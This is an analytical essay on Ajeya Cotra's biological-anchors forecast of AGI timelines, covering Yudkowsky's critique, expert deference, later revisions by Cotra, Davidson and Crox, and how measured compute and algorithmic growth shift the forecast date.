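Humbali calls his preferred date a base rate, a term that normally means how often something has happened in similar cases. In the 1988 part of the dialogue, he wants uncertain people to centre their forecasts on 2010. By 2006 he regards that as youthful enthusiasm and centres them on the computation done by evolution instead. In 2020 he chooses 2050. Yudkowsky doesn't accept any of these as a base rate, for the same reason he rejects the anchors.

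He also asks whether he should defer to the person on the street, or to a poll of everybody on Earth. Humbali is horrified, because he means the people he spends time with and considers credible. He admits that their opinions fell about equally on both sides of his own, so deferring to them hardly moved him. Humbali is a caricature, and Matthew Barnett and other commenters complained that Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man. But more reasonable forecasters also have to decide whom to defer to.

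There is a respectable version of his advice. A forecaster can treat Cotra's curve as one opinion and average it with their own. If they give it a weight of w, their new probability for any date is

(1 − w) × their own probability + w × the curve's probability.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2052. Cotra's curve gives 50%, so if they give it a weight of one quarter, they should move to 72.5%. With the same weight, someone who started at 20% should move up to 27.5%. The report can therefore move a forecast in either direction, and how far depends on how much the forecaster trusts it.

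The forecaster also needs to ask what else might be true if their own view is wrong. If they split the same quarter evenly between Cotra's curve and a forecast of a 95% chance of AGI by 2052, their probability falls only from 80% to 78%. Humbali gets a larger shift by assuming that the report is the only alternative.

Even this average may be a mistake for somebody who expects AGI early. If Karnofsky is right that the report sets limits on the date, its 50% is closer to a minimum than to a best guess, and 80% is consistent with that. Karnofsky accepts that the report gives people no reason to change an early date they hold on other grounds. Their only reason to move later would be trust in Cotra's own judgment, since she did treat the curve as a rough central estimate. But anybody who deferred to her in 2020 should have moved their date ten years earlier in 2022, when she changed her mind.

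The commenter Aryeh Englander made a better case for deference than Humbali does. He asked why he should expect to judge the arguments more accurately than Yudkowsky and his opponents, who had read everything he had and more, and still disagreed. Yudkowsky also relied on reasoning he said he couldn't put into words. Readers couldn't check it, so they had to either estimate how likely he was to have good reasons or ignore the possibility that he did. Englander concluded that judging a person's ability and knowledge is sometimes the most accurate method available, even if it is not ideal. He was replying to Eli Tyre, another commenter, who thought people learned more by examining the arguments themselves.

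Both can be right, because people come to understand a subject by examining arguments, while Englander wanted to know what to believe in the meantime. But his reasoning gives some weight to Yudkowsky's opinion as well as Cotra's, so it doesn't lead to 2050 in particular. A record of accurate AGI forecasts would help in setting the weights, but nobody has one. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the field still has no resolved predictions to check its methods against.

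The expert opinion that a modest person might defer to has changed. In the same report, the central estimates from several methods now cluster in the 2030s. Somebody with a median of 2037 who had moved to 2045 in 2021 out of respect for the experts would now move back for the same reason. Experts should change their minds when evidence comes in, so this is no argument against ever listening to them. But it means that people who defer to expert opinion share its errors until they are corrected, and that Humbali was wrong to treat the opinion of his time as the natural forecast for someone who doesn't know.

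### How the report affected its readers

Karnofsky wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's method was the "biggest non-trust-based input" into his view of when transformative AI was likely. The phrase implies that he also relied on people he trusted. In answer to a comment, he said he didn't think he had an estimate from any other method that was good enough to justify ignoring hers, although somebody else might have one.

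He also said that the report had made his own expected date later, because Cotra's work had shown him that arguments for an early date that start from the brain's computing power were weaker than he had thought. He suspected that the report had made other people's dates earlier.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Davidad described many well-read people as treating a biological quantity as the least computation AGI could need. If they choose evolution's total computation, which Cotra projects won't have an even chance of being affordable until about 2090, they will expect AGI around 2100 or later. Cotra treats the same total as an amount that would probably be enough, with a good chance that much less would do. Any of these people who accept her view have to move their date earlier, even if they learn nothing else from the report.

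Davidad thought this use was narrow but possibly important. He also suggested that the report's median, about thirty years away as Platt's Law predicts, made it acceptable to people who would have dismissed anything sooner, and that they could then lower the weight on the largest anchors themselves. He gave no evidence that Cotra chose her weights for this purpose. If she had, the median would reflect her readers' expectations, and they would be wrong to treat it as independent evidence.

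ESRogs, another commenter, didn't see why the biological figures should have such a narrow use. In ESRogs's view, someone who had no idea whether AGI was one year away or 10,000 should learn a great deal from how much computation the brain and evolution used, even without knowing how efficiently machines would use computation compared with brains. Davidad largely agreed, saying that his own expectations drew partly on these figures and that someone with no other model of how AGI might arrive would do well to start from Open Philanthropy's distribution.

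This seems right, and also suggests why the report is less useful to people who already have a view. The report gives good reason to think that AGI is more likely to arrive this century than in a thousand years. It can't settle whether AGI will arrive in 2035 or 2050, because that depends on methods nobody has found yet.

Yudkowsky's worry that a long report lends authority to its number applies most to people who can't tell these uses apart. Cotra had listed many ways she could be wrong, but Yudkowsky thought she should have concluded that there was too much uncertainty to keep the estimate. Scott Alexander noted on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra's draft was officially informal but ran to 169 pages and was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

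There is some evidence for this worry, though not much. Karnofsky moved his date later because he had studied the arguments, which is what a report is for. But the person who was offended by Yudkowsky's refusal to compromise had apparently treated the report's date as a default and expected others to justify departing from it. Cotra had written that she alone was responsible for the conclusions, but that disclaimer evidently reached fewer people than her date did. In Yudkowsky's essay, a character named after the foundation calls her work "our report" and says that the leadership takes it very seriously.

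## Why the 2020 report's date now looks too late

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15% in 2020) and 60% by 2050.

The most important change was to what she was forecasting. She had pictured a system that could do almost anything a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought a system that could automate most machine-learning research would be enough, because it would soon produce systems with the remaining abilities. If people alone would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI researchers that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one.

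She also came to doubt that training needed long horizons. She had thought it did because a transformative system must learn new skills as efficiently as a person. But a system that writes code for AI research may not need to, because it can train on a huge amount of existing code, and much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself. She therefore explicitly gave weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain would be enough.

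Other changes were smaller. Her estimate of how many FLOP a dollar bought in 2020 was too low by a factor of nearly ten. She now expected profitable AI to attract research money, and AI tools to do some of the research, so that chips and algorithms would improve faster than she had projected. Deep learning had also gone two more years without stalling. She was surprised at how little commercial use people had made of language models, which pointed to a later date, but she wrote this a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

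Later reviewers found the report's largest error in its assumed rate of algorithmic progress, which she had not singled out. One commenter had heard that newer data suggested the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was halving every year, and had asked whether she still assumed it took two and a half years.

### Forecast growth and measured growth

Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, built some of these changes into a new model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). The model keeps the idea that AI improves steadily with effective compute, and adds a loop in which AI that can do part of the research speeds up the rest. Its target, AI that can readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional, differs from Cotra's. Like hers, it assumes that AGI will come from scaling up current methods rather than from a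 new paradigm, as Open Philanthropy's copy of the report states.

Astral Codex Ten gives the median date in Davidson's model as 2043. John Crox, who later checked the model against data, gives about 2040 for full automation of the economy. In 2025, both writers still considered these dates too late, even though the loop had barely begun to operate.

Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, compared the model's growth rates with those Epoch AI measured. Scott Alexander used the comparison in his 2026 post-mortem on Cotra's report, but his figures differ from Crox's.

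| Yearly growth | Cotra's inputs, 2025 to 2040 | Forecast, in Astral Codex Ten | Measured, in Astral Codex Ten | Measured, in Crox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training run | 1.9 times | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times | 4 to 5 times |
| Algorithms | 1.2 to 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 3.0 times | 3 times |
| Effective compute | 2.3 to 2.6 times | 3.6 times | 10.7 times | about 12 times |

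(The first column multiplies out the halving and doubling times in Cotra's report, and the 2.8 is what Alexander's other two forecast figures imply.)

Alexander gives 3.6 as the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected, but his post also gives 3.6 as the measured growth of physical compute alone. Crox gives 2.5 for Davidson's model. The gap between forecast and measurement may therefore be wider than Alexander's figures suggest.

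Cotra's forecast uses a growth rate that falls over time. It assumes that someone will spend $1 billion on a training run in 2025, when a dollar will buy four times as much computation as in 2020. That run would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP, 4,000 times as much as the largest run of 2019. With better algorithms included, effective compute grows by a factor of about 6.6 a year until 2025, 2.4 a year until 2040, and 1.7 a year after that, when spending can grow only as fast as the economy. The average over the first twelve years is about 3.6 a year, which may be how Alexander got his figure.

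Cotra's forecast of physical compute for 2025 was good, if anything slightly high. Training GPT-4.5 took an estimated 10^26 FLOP or more, and Crox cites an Epoch AI estimate that it cost about $400 million. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* had already argued that her forecast of $1 billion in spending for 2025 was too high.

The report's larger error was underestimating algorithmic progress. By Alexander's figures, this accounts for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. By Cotra's own inputs for the years after 2025, it accounts for a little over half, and the rest comes from companies buying computation faster than she expected by then.

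### From growth rates to a date

A date follows from two numbers. If AGI needs G more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and effective compute grows g times a year, the wait is

years = G / log₁₀(g).

The largest training runs around 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP, and the middle of Cotra's distribution is close to 10^35, so the gap G is about twelve orders of magnitude. At 3.6 times a year, closing it takes 21.6 years, and AGI becomes affordable in late 2041. At 10.7 times a year, it takes 11.7 years, and AGI becomes affordable in late 2031.

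An error in the requirement moves the date less than one might expect. If the true figure is ten times higher or lower, the date moves by 1.8 years at the slower rate and by one year at the faster one. Cotra's figure for the price of computation in 2020 was off by a factor of nearly ten, so correcting it accounted for only two or three of the ten years by which she moved her median. Alexander similarly thinks that all three of her horizon anchors were off by at least a factor of ten, because AI will need to handle tasks that take people weeks or months before it can seriously speed up its own development. But he doesn't think this changed the date much, because the forecast covers so many orders of magnitude.

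The slower calculation gives 2041, but the median of Cotra's curve is 2052, mostly because her forecast has growth slowing in later years. On her inputs, effective compute rises by 4.1 orders of magnitude from 2020 to 2025 and by 5.6 from 2025 to 2040. It then grows by a factor of 1.7 a year, so the remaining 2.3 orders of magnitude take another ten years, and it reaches 10^35 FLOP in 2050.

The remaining two years come from how Cotra combined her anchors. Her curve includes a 10% chance that none of them would be enough, so it reaches 50% only when the probability is about 56% assuming at least one of them is enough.

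The same calculation can test Alexander's claim that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. The table below changes only algorithmic progress and keeps Cotra's assumptions about spending and chip prices.

| Algorithmic progress | Crossing date for 10^35 FLOP, with no limit on progress | Crossing date if progress stops at a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
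| Requirement halves every 3 years, as in Cotra's report | 2050 | 2050 |
| Requirement halves every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown measured | 2040 | 2050 |
| Requirement falls threefold every year, as Epoch AI measured | 2033 | 2050 |

Alexander is right if progress has no limit, since the third row is only about a year later than the date from correcting everything. But Cotra did set limits, which a commenter quotes from her report in the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). She let algorithms reduce the requirement by at most about two orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, three for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, four for the long-horizon anchor and five for evolution.

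If the limit is three, faster progress makes no difference to the date. Even at her slow rate, algorithms have saved a factor of 1,000 by 2050, and at the faster rates they save it sooner and then stop. In every case somebody has to wait until 10^32 FLOP of physical computation is affordable. (The calculation treats the limit as a hard stop, and in her model progress tails off gradually, but the effect is similar.)

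Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress were therefore as big a mistake as her rate. For the rest of the century, she allowed two orders of magnitude of progress for her short-horizon anchor and three for her medium-horizon one. At a threefold gain every year, algorithms would have reached those limits in 2024 and 2026. Alexander's post quotes her reasons for the rate at length but does not discuss the limits.

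### What critics said in 2022

Two critics noticed weaknesses in these inputs before the later data was available. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued in 2022 that Cotra's model rested mostly on the assumption that Moore's Law would continue. If chips keep getting cheaper for long enough, even an extremely expensive way of making AI becomes affordable.

According to a commenter's summary of Nostalgebraist's figures, about three more orders of magnitude of computation raised the report's probability from 34% to 52%, and about four more raised it to 78%. Nostalgebraist thought these jumps were strange. The commenter replied that they are expected when a forecast spreads its probability over some twenty orders of magnitude, since each one then adds about the same amount. That seems right, and it shows how directly the report's answer depends on the growth rates.

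On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander disagrees with nostalgebraist about Moore's Law, since AGI now looks likely to arrive before chips stop improving. He says continued progress in chips was one of many background assumptions, and that the model was useful if one accepted them. But he calls nostalgebraist "spiritually correct" for seeing that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Nostalgebraist had mentioned in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress was based on a single paper about image classifiers. He did not blame Cotra for saying which inputs she had spent little time on, but thought she had spent her time on the wrong ones.

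Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, went through Cotra's inputs one at a time in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). He assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every 1.3 to 1.6 years. He thought Cotra's evidence left out progress from compilers, software libraries and other tools that get more out of a chip, and that AI would increasingly help with the research.

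Hobbhahn also cut the computing power an AI would need, from Cotra's assumption of ten times the brain's to a median of about a third of the brain's. He argued that people learn from little data and on a tight energy budget, so a machine without those limits could work with a smaller model. He reduced the weight on the evolution anchor from 10% to 3% and on the genome anchor from 10% to 1%. These changes moved the model's median date from 2052 to 2036.

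Hobbhahn's most useful criticism was that he thought the model was overconfident, because Cotra had given probability distributions for the requirement but a single fixed value for each anchor's rate of algorithmic progress and for the price of chips. Alexander agrees that this hid how much those inputs mattered. In the simplified calculation, a forecaster who gave equal odds to halving times of three years and sixteen months would have put half the probability near 2040. According to Alexander, Cotra's curve gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the current median.

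Only one of Hobbhahn's changes to Cotra's model delayed AGI. It assumed that chips would improve more slowly, and he withdrew it because he had measured performance at a higher numerical precision than machine learning uses. In December 2023 he moved his median to 2030 or earlier. In a later comment he put "substantial probability mass" on an AI that could automate most current jobs arriving before 2026, and none did. Moving Cotra's forecast earlier was right, but further moves in the same direction were not necessarily right.

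### Where the year 2030 comes from

Alexander writes that when Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers, it gave AGI in 2030. He leaves out that Crox not only changed the growth rates but also lowered the compute requirement by almost four orders of magnitude.

| Version of the forecast | Central date |
|---|---|
| Cotra's model, 2020 | 2052 |
| Cotra's own view, 2022 | about 2040 |
| Hobbhahn's best guess from Cotra's model, 2022 | 2036 |
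| Davidson's model, 2023 | 2040 to 2043 |
| Crox, with measured growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Crox, with the lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Crox, with both | late 2028 |
| Crox, mean of his scenarios, 2025 | 2030 |

Updating the growth rates alone moves the date by about five years, and Crox calls this change straightforward and uncontroversial. He says his change to the requirement is more debatable.

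Crox estimates that the best systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and he puts those systems at roughly 10^27 FLOP in 2022 terms. Davidson had judged that going from automating 1% of tasks to automating all of them takes about six orders of magnitude of effective compute. Working forward from the 2024 systems, Crox gets a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP for full automation, compared with Davidson's 10^36.

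He admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data, and says the predictions would shift substantially if it were 0.25% or 15%. His evidence is suggestive at best. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, found that the models of late 2024 scored about as well on research engineering tasks as people did in four hours, but people improved much more when they had longer.

Crox's scenarios show the effect. In the aggressive one, the models of 2024 can automate 10% of AI research tasks, and full automation comes by the end of 2026. In the conservative one, they can automate 1%, progress slows sharply, and full automation comes in the mid-2030s. In his central scenario, AI automates at least 10% of research tasks by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026 and half by the end of 2027. These milestones make it easier to check than most AGI forecasts, but anyone checking it has to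 decide how to count research tasks, the difficulty Crox started with.

The new requirement matters to the dispute with Yudkowsky because it no longer comes from biology. Crox starts from what existing systems can do and adds a judgment about how much further they have to go. Kokotajlo had already shown that the crossing model works without the anchors. If 2030 turns out to be right, that will be evidence that the crossing model is useful, but little evidence about whether a count of synapses was a good place to start.

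### Which side the error favours

Alexander thinks the report's history mostly vindicates Cotra's approach and is good news for forecasting, because correcting two inputs gives a date that would have looked prescient. But he also warns that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project".

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right about the direction but not about the new paradigm, which Alexander thinks hasn't appeared. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* concludes more simply that Cotra's forecast was bad and Yudkowsky's was much better.

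Yudkowsky's side has a good reply to the claim that the method needed only a correction. The input that was wrong was knowledge of algorithms, which he had said in 2021 nobody could graph. Researchers measured the threefold yearly gain by looking back over those years, which a forecaster in 2020 could not have done.

Cotra's date was late only partly because of bad luck. The simplified calculation gives 2040 with Hernandez and Brown's own figure and no limit on progress. Her cautious adjustment of that figure and her limits on progress therefore put her ten years further from current forecasts than the evidence she had would have allowed. Better data would have closed the remaining seven-year gap.

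Some readers share Yudkowsky's suspicion of adjustable inputs and think Cotra would have changed another input if this one had been faster. Her 2022 revision gives them some support. She made several defensible changes, nearly all of which moved the date earlier, and attributed them mostly to further thought and conversation, not to events. Alexander replies that she had little freedom because Hernandez and Brown's study was the only one of its kind at the time, and that her other inputs were roughly right. She had a little more freedom than he allows, but that isn't evidence that she used it to reach an acceptable year.

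In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky summarised his old answer to Cotra as saying that neither of them knew, that her premises were clearly false, and that if she insisted on knowing which way her date was wrong, it was too late. When commenters pointed out that Kokotajlo had got much earlier dates from the same model, Yudkowsky asked why anybody who could get either 2030 or 2050 from it shouldn't "admit that the intuition comes first".

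A commenter answered by comparing Cotra's model to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying quantities such as the number of suitable planets. Drake's own inputs implied between a thousand and a hundred million civilisations, and astronomers have found none. The commenter saw no error in the structure of the equation or the model, only in the numbers put into them. This is a fair defence of the model's logic, but an equation that gives anything from a thousand to a hundred million is a poor way to find out how many civilisations there are. Yudkowsky's complaint about Cotra's model is roughly the same.

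Another commenter there, who broadly defends the foundation, called forecasts from computing power the worst way to predict AGI "except all those other approaches that have been tried". This commenter blamed the late date mainly on something else Cotra had left out, the help that AI would give to AI research before it became transformative. Davidson's model included that help, which moved the median by ten years on Alexander's figures. But this effect is forecast for the late 2020s, so it can't explain why effective compute grew so much faster than expected before 2025.

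### Whether the new date will hold

All of these verdicts compare one forecast with another. As of October 2026 nobody has built AGI, so researchers have tested the 2020 model's growth rates but not its estimate of the computing power AGI requires. One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2025 post inferred from Yudkowsky's jokes and bets that he expected AI capable of ending humanity by about 2028 to 2030. The commenter judged that Yudkowsky will have done better than Cotra if such a system arrives before 2037 and worse if it arrives later, and gave the earlier outcome a 55% chance.

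More recent measurements suggest that algorithms are improving even faster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training computation needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year between 2023 and 2025, including gains from training after the first phase. Two years at the higher rate would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 3,600, compared with nine at the rate in Alexander's post.

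The estimate is probably too high. A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* argued that developers increasingly tune newer models to do well on the tests, and that test questions leak into training data. The post's author accepted both as important limitations. Some of the saving may also be computation that has moved from training to answering. Like the earlier estimates, this one covers only matching an existing result.

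Growth in physical compute is more likely to fall short. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, say it is unclear whether compute will keep growing at its current rate to 2030. In their model, spending on compute also drives progress in algorithms, so a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. Crox expects the current pace to last only until about 2030, because after that a company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for one generation of models. Cotra made a similar point in 2022 when asked why her yearly probability of transformative AI fell from nearly 4% before 2040 to 1% after it. She said a spending boom that had not led to transformative AI by then would be hard to keep up.

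The late-2031 date in the faster calculation depends on energy supply. Reaching twelve orders of magnitude by then would take a training run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, and Crox lists energy supply as a constraint from about 10^29.

A slowdown in 2030 would not by itself bring back Cotra's date. Suppose effective compute grows at the measured rate of 10.7 times a year until 2030, then at the 2.4 times a year implied by her inputs. If AGI requires 10^35 FLOP, the date when compute reaches that level moves from late 2031 to about 2035, because most of the growth needed would have happened by 2030. If it requires 10^38 FLOP, the median for Cotra's long-horizon anchor, the date would be about 2043. At the slower rate, each factor of ten in the requirement adds 2.7 years instead of one, so if the spending boom ends before AGI arrives, the size of the requirement, which nobody has measured, will matter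 more again.
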